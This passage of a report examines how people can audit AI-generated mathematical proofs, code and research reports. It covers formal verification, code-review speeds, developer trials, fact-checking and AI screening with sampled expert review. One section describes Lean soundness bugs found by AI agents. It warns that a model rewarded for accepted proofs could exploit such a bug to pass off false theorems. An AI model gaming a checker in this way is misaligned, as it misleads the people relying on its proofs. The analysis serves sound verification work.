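In the *FORMALTCS* review, experts first collected the definitions that a theorem relied on and rewrote the theorem so that a reader could understand it without the paper. They then compared the Lean version with this rewritten version, looking for added assumptions and weakened conclusions. They checked the auxiliary results in the same way and made sure the proof contained no placeholders or extra axioms. When the proof was complete, a different expert reviewed everything from the beginning. The finished proofs averaged 1,888 lines.

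Wang and colleagues do not report how long this took. If two experts each spent two hours on a statement and its definitions, OpenAI's 300 results would take 1,200 hours, or about $102,000 at $85 an hour. That is far less than refereeing 300 research papers would take, but the time per statement could range from minutes for one in familiar terms to days for one that builds on a dozen new definitions.

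A second formal statement can help, because if two people formalize the same theorem independently, a program can try to prove that each version implies the other. Wang and colleagues used this test to score models' formal statements against the experts' versions. The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded on 11.2% of theorems in up to eight attempts. Some of its other answers may have been right, because the program counts two statements as different unless it finds a proof in both directions.

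Reviewers can also test definitions on examples. A definition of "solid" should include a cube, and someone should decide whether it includes a picture frame. If a theorem has many assumptions, the author can give one object that satisfies all of them, which rules out contradictory assumptions such as a prime number being divisible by 4. These tests take much less time than reading a proof, and a proof checker's kernel can check them too.

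### Errors in the checker itself

The kernel is software, so it can contain mistakes. DeMillo and Lipton describe what Tao called the "summer of Lean soundness bugs" in 2026, when people used AI agents to search for weaknesses in Lean. Some attacks got false axioms past the commands that are supposed to reveal them. The kernel also accepted invalid proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Nanoda, a separately written checker, failed to detect the errors because it shared some of Lean's blind spots. Adding checkers, like adding human readers, is therefore less useful if they can all fail in the same way.

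DeMillo and Lipton warn of a "Single Point of Collapse". In formal logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so if one false result entered a shared library, a model could use it to prove anything, and the error might spread through thousands of later proofs that nobody reads. The danger seems greatest when developers reward a model for getting proofs accepted, because exploiting a bug could be easier than proving a hard theorem.

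Even so, these bugs are a weaker objection than wrong statements. Unlike refereed papers, stored proofs can all be rechecked by computer once someone repairs the kernel, and any that relied on the bug will fail. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark of independent proof checkers, went live in 2026, according to Lean's project news.

An auditor can take precautions that take little effort. The tests in *FORMALTCS* recompile each proof under strict settings, list its axioms and run it again through a fresh copy of the kernel. They also ban shortcuts such as a command that accepts the result of compiled code without a proof. Running a separately written checker as well takes only computer time. For an important theorem, all of this is worth doing before paying an expert to read the statement.

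### Knowing that and understanding why

Neither a nine-line statement nor a certificate explains why a theorem is true. DeMillo and Lipton compare a formal proof that nobody can read to a single bit of information, verified or not verified. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results that Lean has verified, but regards this as basically an appeal to authority. He would not say he knew such a result was true until he had studied it and convinced himself.

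Tao divides work on a problem into five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, communicating it clearly, having other mathematicians digest and accept it, and building it into the standard theory of the field. AI has sped up the first two much more than the others. He finds that models often explain trivial steps at length and the new idea only briefly. Better writing might not fully solve this, because a polished AI text can make every step look equally easy. People tend to leave traces where they struggled with a proof, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, and these show readers where to slow down.

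Length also makes proofs harder to check. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) cites Tao's observation that AI agents write much longer proofs than people would and rarely find the reorganizations that would make them readable. Formal libraries maintained by agents could grow faster than anyone can read them. The paper raises the question of what it would mean for a community to know a result that none of its members has read.

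Making an AI proof understandable takes another kind of work, which Trombetti calls "humanization." For a 50-page proof, this means removing detours, supplying missing steps and producing perhaps five pages that a student could learn from. Humanizing a proof can take longer than checking it, and checking it first only removes the risk of spending that time on a false result.

Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on what the proof is for. An engineer who relies on a theorem needs to know that it is true and exactly when it applies, and a reviewed formal statement provides both. A mathematician who wants to extend the method needs to understand the argument, as does an auditor who wants to judge whether a model's approach would work elsewhere.

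### Answers that are quick to check

Some results can be checked without months of refereeing or a formal proof. The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions that use only polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. For example, the function that turns (x, y) into (x + y², y) is undone by the one that turns (x, y) into (x − y², y). A determinant calculated from a function's derivatives measures how much the function stretches space near each point, and in this example the determinant is 1 everywhere. The conjecture states that whenever this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial function undoes the original one.

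By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. To check such a counterexample, a person or a simple program calculates the Jacobian determinant and confirms that two different inputs give the same output, which means no function can recover the input. The checker can ignore the model's search, including any errors in it. Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), calls the example extremely quick to verify and considers it highly unlikely that anyone would have found it by brute force.

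According to Leech and colleagues, 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release are counterexamples, but not all counterexamples are as easy to check as the Jacobian one, which is a single function that anyone can test. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture was also a counterexample, and it needed nine mathematicians to check it. It describes infinitely many arrangements of points, so checking it requires a general argument.

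## Checking code and written arguments

A person checking a reasoning chain can run the code if it ends in a program, and can usually look up sources if it ends in a report. This makes both easier to check than an informal proof, where a person has to judge every inference. But a program that passes all its tests can still do the wrong thing, and a report can reach the wrong conclusion from correctly cited sources.

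### What tests leave to a reviewer

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with what the test's author expected. A human reviewer also checks whether the program does what people wanted, whether its design fits the rest of the system, whether an attacker could abuse it, and whether the next programmer can change it safely.

Suppose a shop wants a discount code that takes 20% off an order. An AI agent writes the feature and some tests, which all pass, but each test applies the code only once. A customer who enters the code five times then pays 33% of the price. The shop never wrote down that a code works only once per order, because everyone there knew it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behavior that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work. They rarely cause the failures that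 automated tools detect. Anthropic tested four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest methods worked best. A model might well spot the repeated discount, but someone from the shop would have to confirm that it was a mistake.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, which examines faults in coding benchmarks, explains that open-source programmers often write tests to validate one specific change. Those tests can reject a different solution to the same problem.

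METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, tested how often reviewers would reject AI-written code that passes automatic tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers (the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts) reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the automatic tests of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and were not told which patches were AI-written.

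The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR scaled the AI results to that baseline: a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would have failed review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on problems that take a person about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but only on problems that take about eight minutes when judged by the maintainers.

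Some rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others failed to fix the reported problem or broke other code. These failures matter more to an auditor who only needs the program to work. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The models are also at least a year old, and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems.

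The 68% figure also shows how much reviewers disagree. Nearly a third of the changes that real projects had accepted failed a second review, even though the average human patch in the sample changed only about 17 lines. Some of this disagreement arose because the maintainers were judging old problems without their usual automated tools. An auditor should still expect competent reviewers to disagree about whether code is acceptable, and should tell them whether style counts.

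### How fast people can read code

Since the 1970s, software engineers have studied code inspection, in which people read a program to find its errors. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), which applies the method to spreadsheets, recommends inspecting about 100 to 200 lines an hour in sessions of at most two hours. It cites measurements by Basili and Perricone and by Russell, from the early 1990s. The last column below shows the inspection speed multiplied by the share of lines in which inspectors found errors.

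| Study | Lines read per hour | Errors found per 1,000 lines | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basili and Perricone | 50 | 16 | 0.8 |
| | 150 | 12 | 1.8 |
| | 200 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Russell | 150 | 37 | 5.6 |
| | 450 | 15 | 6.8 |
| | 750 | 8 | 6.0 |

Russell's inspectors found about six errors an hour at every speed. A reviewer with 100 hours and far more code than they can read would therefore find about as many errors by skimming as by reading closely. Approving a particular program calls for slow reading, because at 750 lines an hour the inspectors found less than a quarter as many errors per 1,000 lines as they did at slow speeds. Part of this difference may arise because people read faster when code has few errors.

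These studies count the errors that inspectors found but don't estimate how many they missed. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) estimates the share found in five avionics projects. Programmers who reviewed their own code at over 700 lines an hour found 14% of the defects. Colleagues who then inspected it at a little over 200 lines an hour found 68% of the defects present at that stage. Speed is only one possible reason for the gap, because the colleagues were also new to the code. If nothing else removed any defects, 28% would have remained after both reviews.

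People often read faster than the guidelines recommend. *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013) reports speeds of 550 to 685 lines an hour across three rounds of inspection and describes them as consistent with industry experience. The count included blank lines and comments, and checklists directed the inspectors to certain parts of the code, so their true reading speed was lower.

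More readers find more errors, but they still miss some. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), another paper on spreadsheets, cites an experiment in which working in groups of three doubled the detection rate. It also estimates that even several rounds of inspection find only about 90% of errors. Shorter pieces of code also seem to help. In one report, inspectors found 72% more errors when modules were smaller.

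All these figures come from code that people wrote, mostly decades ago. AI-written code may have fewer slips but more misunderstandings of what someone wanted, and misunderstandings are harder to find by reading line by line. An auditor can use 200 lines an hour as a starting point, then plant errors in a sample to see what checkers miss at that speed.

### Experienced developers using AI

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial that measured people reviewing AI code as they worked. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 developers completed 246 real tasks in large projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task.

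When they could use AI, the developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, or about 11 minutes of a two-hour task. They accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated, and most reported making major changes to its code. The tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it. Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%. An auditor who asks reviewers whether an AI tool saves time could be told that it does when it actually slows them down.

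Reviewing explains only part of the slowdown, since the developers also wrote prompts, waited for the AI and spent more time idle. The 11 minutes are a low estimate of review time because they cover only developers checking output they had requested, in code they knew well. A colleague usually reviewed the finished patch too, but the trial did not measure that time. Someone new to the project would need longer than either the developer or the colleague.

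METR paid these developers $150 an hour. At that wage, one careful reading of a 10,000-line program at 200 lines an hour would cost $7,500.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
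| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but considers the new data very weak evidence of how much. Many developers declined to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. The lower pay of $50 an hour probably discouraged people too.

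*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall and a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This fits METR's suspicion that the missing tasks were the ones where AI helps most.

Timing the work has also become harder. Developers who run several agents at once told METR that they struggled to say how long a task took, because they worked on something else while an agent ran. An auditor who wants to measure the effort code review takes should time the review separately and ask reviewers to finish one patch before starting another.

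### When agents write faster than people read

If agents write more code each day than people can read, either unreviewed code piles up or people read faster. Suppose five reviewers each read 150 lines an hour for four hours a day, and so cover 3,000 lines a day. If agents triple the team's output to 9,000 lines a day, the backlog grows by two days' reading every day. The reviewers could keep up by reading 450 lines an hour, but at that speed Russell's inspectors found only 15 errors per 1,000 lines, compared with 37 at 150 lines an hour. A short queue is therefore poor evidence that review is working, and auditors should also check how fast reviewers are reading.

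Even the modest AI tools of a few years ago seem to have shifted work toward reviewers. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied open-source projects after the arrival of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The most experienced developers reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less original code. Today's agents write much more code than Copilot did then, so these figures probably understate the current burden.

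One response is to review the plan instead of the code. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype built with Microsoft Research, has a team agree on what the software should do before an agent writes it. The agent must then supply a formal proof that the code does this, or tests where proof is impossible. GitHub Next expects people to spend more time on the plan and much less on reading code, but has not measured the difference.

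Older evidence gives the idea some support. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) found that inspecting a design took about half as much effort on average as inspecting code, perhaps because designs are more abstract and easier to understand. The saving depends on having a way to make sure the code follows the design.

### Proving that software is correct

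Formal verification provides such a guarantee. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and a proof checker confirms that the program meets it on every input the specification covers. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) says he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and that he would prefer AI code with such a proof to code written by hand.

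Until recently, formal verification took too much human effort for most software. seL4, a small operating system core, has 8,700 lines of C code. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, cites the seL4 team's finding that they spent about ten times as long on the proof as on designing and writing the program.

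AI models have reduced this effort. Computer scientist Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify a safety check in the programming language Move. Lean FRO (2026), the organization that develops Lean, reports that he finished in 27 working days and estimated that the work would have taken five to six months without AI, about four times as long. He still had to supply the new ideas, and the part about function calls took two days.

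*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how its two authors verified xv6, a small teaching operating system, in 102 days. They wrote 6,058 prompts with a median length of 13 words, and Claude ran for 2,153 hours. If each prompt took five minutes of human attention, including reading what Claude had done, the total would be about 500 hours.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem extended this to widely used software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 900,000 hours to read them, or 450 working years.

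Nobody has to read those lines, and people did not have to invent most of the specifications either, because the libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs to check for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project turned the properties these tests check into theorems. Each theorem states that a program built from the library exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes.

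A reader still has to decide whether that property is enough. A decompression library that turned every file into an empty one could satisfy it. The theorems also assume a program that does one thing at a time, a fixed amount of memory, and a mathematical model of the processor and of the Linux operating system. If the model is wrong, the real program may crash anyway. Claude also patched bugs it found, so anyone relying on a proof should check that they are running the version the proof covers.

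The part that people still have to read can be long. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs of security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a key today can't use it to read old messages. Google DeepMind's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions that people have to trust. At 200 lines an hour, one reader would need 130 hours for the trusted part and 32,500 hours for the proof. The trusted part is 0.4% as long as the proof, but three times as long as seL4.

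People working this way focus on decisions. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), one researcher spent five weeks directing agents that built and verified a chain of components, from application code down to a processor design. The researcher reviewed no proofs and concentrated on statements, designs and settling disputed points.

The company Theorem argues that this work doesn't have to grow with the amount of code. In its *lf-lean* project, people write one program that generates all the specifications, and the company reports a 350-fold speedup over manual verification. The project translated material from Rocq, another proof language, into Lean, so a single rule could define a correct translation for every item. Few software projects have one rule that covers every feature, and a mistake in such a rule would affect everything checked against it.

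Mistakes can occur in the trusted part. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes verifying the mathematics behind the company's system VEIL. The work took one to two times as long as writing the original paper and uncovered a real bug. Some mistakes in the trusted definitions made theorems weaker than the paper's claims. The team found most of the problems only after it built a tool to make the definitions easier to review, and it recommends building one as early as possible.

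Verified software can also fail outside the part that the proof covers. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes fuzz-tested a verified version of the compression library zlib and found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software that runs Lean programs. Ordinary testing is therefore still worthwhile after a proof.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the property proved and everything the proof assumes. He points out that a person can check a bug report directly, whereas a proof about all inputs depends on definitions and machine models that are hard to review. Following his rule would take developers almost no effort, and auditors would know what to read.

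### Comparing claims with sources

Reports and other written arguments have no tests or proof checker, but a person can split the text into single claims and compare each with a source. For example, the sentence "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes in physics" claims that she was born in Warsaw, that she was born in 1867, that she won two Nobel Prizes, and that both were in physics. The last claim is false, because her second prize was in chemistry. A reviewer giving the whole sentence one verdict would either reject all of it or overlook the mistake, but one who judged each claim separately would record three of the four as supported.

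Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) made this method standard with *FActScore*. They had people check AI-written biographies against Wikipedia, which supported 58% of ChatGPT's claims. Two people checked part of the material and agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on which system wrote it. Human checking cost about $4 a biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version and used it on 6,500 more biographies, which would have cost $26,000 to check by hand.

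In *Long-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) had a model split responses into claims and check each one with Google searches. On about 16,000 claims that people had judged for *FActScore*, the model agreed with them 72% of the time. The researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements and judged the model correct in 76. Checking with the model cost $0.19 per response, about a twentieth of what human checking cost.

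If those 100 cases were typical, the human verdicts were wrong on about 21% of all claims (76% of the 28% in dispute), even though pairs of checkers had agreed on around nine in ten. This is partly because the people looked only at Wikipedia, while the model could search the web. Two checkers who use the same incomplete source will make the same mistakes and still agree.

Biographies are easy to check because one encyclopedia article covers most of the claims. An AI research report may cite dozens of long documents, and the checker has to find the relevant passage in each. According to the survey of defect detection cited above, the best speed for inspecting documents is about one 300-word page an hour. The survey's evidence comes from software projects, but if the same speed applied to research reports, a 6,000-word report would take 20 hours to check, compared with half an hour to read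 once at 200 words a minute. At $60 an hour, the check would cost $1,200.

Audits of such reports suggest that their citations need this attention. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025) split the answers of AI search and research tools into statements and used an AI judge to compare them with the sources the tools listed. Between 40% and 80% of citations were accurate, depending on the tool. Newer tools may do better, but an auditor can't assume that a cited page supports the sentence that cites it.

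The auditor should tell checkers whether they are judging the truth of a claim or its support in the cited source, because a source can support a false claim or fail to support a true one. Comparing a claim with its citation is quicker and more consistent, while deciding whether it is true may require finding better sources and weighing them against each other.

### When every fact is right and the argument fails

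Checking claims one at a time has the same weakness as checking the steps of a proof one at a time. For example, a report might correctly cite METR's developer trials as finding that developers in late 2025 took 4% to 18% less time with AI, then conclude that AI tools save programmers little. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the trial was missing the developers and tasks likely to benefit most. A checker who read only the table of results would find both figures there, approve the claim, and have no reason to doubt the argument.

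A shift in a word's meaning can mislead here too. Suppose a report says that a model "resolves" 60% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and recommends letting it resolve a company's software problems without review. The benchmark counts a problem as resolved when the patch passes the tests. The company would take the word to mean that the code was ready to use, but METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed.

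Selective evidence is harder to catch. If eight good studies have tested a drug and only three found a benefit, a report can cite those three accurately and recommend the drug. A reader who checks each claim against its source will find no errors, and nothing in the text points to the other five studies. This is a practical risk, because *DeepTRACE* found that AI research tools often gave one-sided answers to debated questions.

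Another problem with judging an argument by its share of supported claims is that every claim counts equally. A report with 99 correct claims out of 100 scores 99% whether the false one is a date in the introduction or the estimate the recommendation depends on. It helps if the checker writes down the conclusion and the few claims it needs before looking anything up. The checker can then judge whether the conclusion would follow if all of those claims were true, which requires knowledge of the subject but no search.

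Finding evidence that a report left out requires a search, and the report's length is a poor guide to how long that will take. A two-page memo on a drug can omit as many studies as a 50-page one. The checker can also never be sure of having found everything. An auditor can set a time limit, such as half a day, and ask the checker to record where they looked, so that a later reader knows what the search could have missed.

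## Spending limited expert time: sampling, AI screening and escalation

At the 2.5 hours per chain that *Hard2Verify* needed, an auditor with 750 expert hours can have about 300 of 10,000 chains read. If the 300 are chosen at random, the auditor can draw firm conclusions about the whole collection. An AI verifier can direct the experts to far more of the bad chains, but then the auditor also has to find out what the verifier misses.

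### What a clean random sample proves

If experts read N randomly chosen chains and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that at most about 3/N of the collection is bad. The same rule applies to planted errors. If a share p of the chains is bad, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when p ≈ 3/N. To show that at most 1% of chains are bad, experts have to read 300 and find nothing wrong, which takes 750 hours and costs about $64,000 at $85 an hour.

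The size of the collection hardly matters. A sample of 300 chains with no errors found gives the same 1% upper bound on the error rate for a collection of 10,000 chains as for one of a million. Spread over a million chains, 750 hours of checking averages 2.7 seconds per chain.

Real experts miss errors, which weakens the bound. If they miss 30% of bad chains, finding none in a sample of 300 shows only that at most 1% of all chains are bad ones they would catch, so the true share of bad chains could be as high as 1.4%. Lowering the bound to 1% again takes 429 readings, or more than 1,070 hours.

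A collection also has to be much better than the bound to be likely to pass. If 0.5% of chains are bad, a sample of 300 will contain no bad chains only 22% of the time. One bad chain in the 300 raises the bound to 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%. The auditor should fix the sample size in advance, because someone who keeps reading until the figures look good will sometimes get a passing result by luck.

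Sampling also doesn't find the bad chains outside the sample. If an audit bounds the error rate at 1%, a set of 10,000 chains could still contain up to 100 bad ones. That may be acceptable for training data, but not for a set of proofs that other people will build on.

### Screening with an AI verifier

A verifier that sorts chains into "flagged" and "passed" lets experts concentrate on the flagged ones. On whole solutions in *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5 flagged 93.7% of the bad ones and passed 85.7% of the good ones. The first column below applies those rates to 1,000 solutions, 100 of them bad. The second column uses the rates of a 2026 verifier, described below, which flagged 94.4% of the bad solutions and at most 5% of the good ones.

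| | GPT-5 | 2026 verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Bad solutions flagged | 93.7 | 94.4 |
| Good solutions flagged | 128.6 | 45.0 |
| Solutions people read | 222.3 | 139.4 |
| Hours, at 2.5 each | 556 | 349 |
| Bad solutions passed | 6.3 | 5.6 |

With GPT-5 screening, experts read about 222 solutions and see 94 of the bad ones, compared with about 22 if they read the same number at random.

About six of the 778 solutions that pass are bad. Checking a random 100 of the 778 takes 250 hours and has a 44% chance of including none of the six. For a 95% chance of including at least one, experts would have to read about 305, which takes longer than reading everything GPT-5 flagged. Sampling the passed solutions is therefore useful mainly for discovering that the screen has failed badly. If all 100 sampled solutions are sound, the auditor knows only that at most about 3% of the passed solutions, or 23, are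 bad.

The GPT-5 rates come from 158 bad solutions and only 42 good ones, so the true share of good solutions it flags could plausibly be from 5% to 29%. Experts would then have to read between about 140 and 350 solutions. The benefit also depends on how common errors are. If only 10 of the 1,000 solutions were bad, GPT-5 would still flag about 141 good ones, and experts would review 15 false alarms for every real error.

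### A newer screen, and a reason to read the other pile

The 2026 figures come from *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026). Its method, OSVerify, separates looking for errors from judging them. One model reads the whole solution, then its halves and quarters, and lists anything that might be wrong. Another judges each alleged error 16 times, deciding each time whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. Each alleged error is scored by the share of those judgments that confirm it. The highest share becomes the solution's score, and the screen rejects solutions whose score reaches a cutoff.

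Nie and colleagues found that the same model was much better at judging specific alleged errors than whole solutions to research-level problems. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its ability to separate bad from good was 0.90 for alleged errors and 0.68 for whole solutions. Experts may also find specific allegations easier to judge, so a screen should give them the alleged error as well as the verdict.

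The figures in the table are for OSVerify combined with the proof-checking method of Barkallah and colleagues. They are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the cutoff using the same solutions they tested on. The researchers counted only 37 good solutions in the set, so the 5% limit allowed only one false alarm.

An auditor has to set the cutoff beforehand, which Nie and colleagues also tried. They ran OSVerify on 100 correct solutions to Putnam problems and picked a cutoff that should, with 90% confidence, reject no more than 5% of correct solutions. On other Putnam problems, it rejected two of 50 correct solutions and 45 of 58 incorrect ones. When they applied the same procedure to plain repeated voting, the resulting cutoff rejected nothing. Setting a cutoff this way requires only solutions known to be correct, which are easier to find for contest problems than for new research.

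Nie and colleagues have people read only the solutions that pass the screen and discard the rest. This makes sense when good solutions are rare, as with attempts on open problems. If 2% of attempts succeed, an expert reading at random goes through 50 for each good one. On research-level problems, with the loss of good solutions limited to 5%, voting rejected 35.9% of bad solutions and OSVerify rejected 58.0%. At the same 2% success rate, experts would read about 34 solutions for each good one that passed voting, which takes 85 hours at 2.5 hours each. With OSVerify, they would read about 23, which takes 57 hours. A bad solution that passes the screen takes up expert time, but the expert can still catch it. A good solution that the screen discards is lost unless someone checks the discarded solutions, so those are the ones to sample.

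When run with stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints the researchers gave it. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions held after revision.

### Why a screen can do worse on new work

Published tests often give the verifier help that it would not have in a real audit. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and models gave each of the 48 resulting proofs a mark out of seven. They measured agreement with a kappa statistic that penalizes large differences more heavily. Two experts reached 0.76 with each other. Models stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 without them. A new result has neither, so an auditor should test an AI screen without them.

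Several models also graded too generously. With a standard prompt and all the reference material, Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.35 marks too many on average and Kimi K2.5 gave 2.24 too many. A screen that gives too many marks passes bad proofs, which is more dangerous than flagging good ones when experts read only what it flags.

Small changes to the prompt can ruin a screen. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) compared 171 grading setups on a computer vision exam marked out of 35. The best setup was off by 1.64 marks on average, while two human graders differed by 2.61. But adding a short instruction to be a strict grader threw 14 of 17 open models off by at least eight marks, and three of them stopped grading altogether. An auditor who edits the prompt, even to make the grading stricter, has to test the screen again.

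### ProofVerifier: accepting AI labels one slice at a time

An auditor can also test AI verdicts separately on each kind of chain and keep them only for the kinds where they prove reliable. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to label proofs for training a verifier.

They first measured how long labeling by hand takes. Four undergraduates judged 864 proofs, 48 for each of 18 competition problems. Two labeled each proof as right or wrong, and a third settled disagreements. This took about 90 hours, or six minutes a proof. Since at least two people read each proof, each reading took about three minutes at most, compared with 90 minutes for the first grading of a solution in *Hard2Verify*. That looks too short to check an olympiad proof closely, even though annotators had to learn each problem only once for 48 proofs and did not judge individual steps.

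For the training set, Yang and colleagues divided the model-written proofs into slices. A slice contains the proofs from one source of problems, one model and one way of prompting it. One slice, for example, holds proofs of Putnam problems that DeepSeek-R1 wrote from scratch. Another holds official Putnam solutions that GPT-5 mini rephrased. The labeling then went as follows:

1. Three AI models judged each proof five times in all: DeepSeek-R1 three times, and GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash once each. The researchers kept a proof only if all five verdicts matched.
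2. For each slice, they generated proofs for 5% of the problems as a pilot.
3. People checked proofs from the pilot in three rounds, which brought the share of the slice they had read to about 0.5%, 1% and 2.5%. The AI verdicts had to match theirs at least 75% of the time in the first round, 80% in the second and 90% in the third.
4. If a slice failed any round, the researchers discarded all of it. If it passed, they generated the rest of the slice and accepted the unanimous AI labels without further reading.

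Of 30 slices, 18 passed, and in those the AI verdicts matched the human ones 94.3% of the time on average. People checked a total of 861 proofs in under 100 hours. Yang and colleagues estimate that labeling by hand all 20,904 proofs in the finished set would have taken at least 1,200 hours.

That estimate needs two corrections. Its assumed rate of 50 hours per 1,000 proofs gives 1,045 hours, not 1,200, and the measured rate was twice as high. It also includes 5,828 proofs that did not go through the slice audit, mainly reference solutions and deliberately empty answers. Labeling the other 15,076 by hand would have taken about 750 hours at the assumed rate and 1,570 at the measured one, roughly 8 to 16 times as long as the audit took.

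The method assumes that AI verdicts are about equally reliable throughout a slice, so that checking a few dozen proofs is enough to judge a thousand. It can fail if the verdicts are, say, good on algebra and poor on combinatorics, or if one kind of verdict is rare. In the slice of olympiad solutions that GPT-5 mini rephrased, people checked 21 unanimous acceptances, which were all correct, and one unanimous rejection, which was wrong. The slice passed with 95% agreement, and its 75 rejections went into the training set.

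Whether a slice passes also depends partly on luck. Yang and colleagues aimed to check at least 30 proofs per slice, but five accepted slices had fewer. They calculate that if 27 of 30 verdicts match, true agreement could be as low as 79.1%, at 90% confidence. A slice with true agreement of 85% would reach 27 of 30 about a third of the time. Because they kept only the slices that did well, the 94.3% average is probably a little too high.

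If it is right, about 860 of the 15,076 labels are wrong. Training on this data still raised the largest ProofVerifier model's accuracy on test proofs from 72.5% to 82.4%. However, the trained models would not be safe screens by themselves, since the smallest caught only about 57% of the faulty proofs in the test set.

### AudioProcessBench: sorting cases by agreement

Instead of accepting or rejecting whole slices, an auditor can let agreement between two AI models decide how much human attention each chain gets. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, used this method on 3,872 chains in which models answered questions about sound recordings. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus each labeled every step as right or wrong, and the researchers sorted the chains into three groups:

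| Agreement between the two models | Human work |
|---|---|
| Complete, including the type of each error | Two people check a random 200 chains |
| Minor differences | Two people label every chain, and a third settles disagreements |
| Large differences | The same, after someone discards chains with poor reasoning or badly divided steps |

Most of the effort goes to chains where the models disagree, so at least one must be wrong. The safety of the arrangement depends on the chains where the models agree, most of which nobody reads. Zhao and colleagues report that the two people checking the 200 chains agreed on the positions of errors over 95% of the time, and take this as a sign that the AI labels are reliable. But as they describe it, the figure measures only how often the two people agreed with each other. An auditor needs to know how often they overturned a label on which both models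 had agreed.

The researchers chose two models from different companies to make shared mistakes less likely. This is sensible but may help less than expected.

### Why agreement between AI verifiers is weak evidence

If two verifiers made mistakes independently, their agreement would be strong evidence. If each were wrong 8% of the time, both would be wrong on 0.64% of cases, and about one in 130 of their agreed verdicts would be false.

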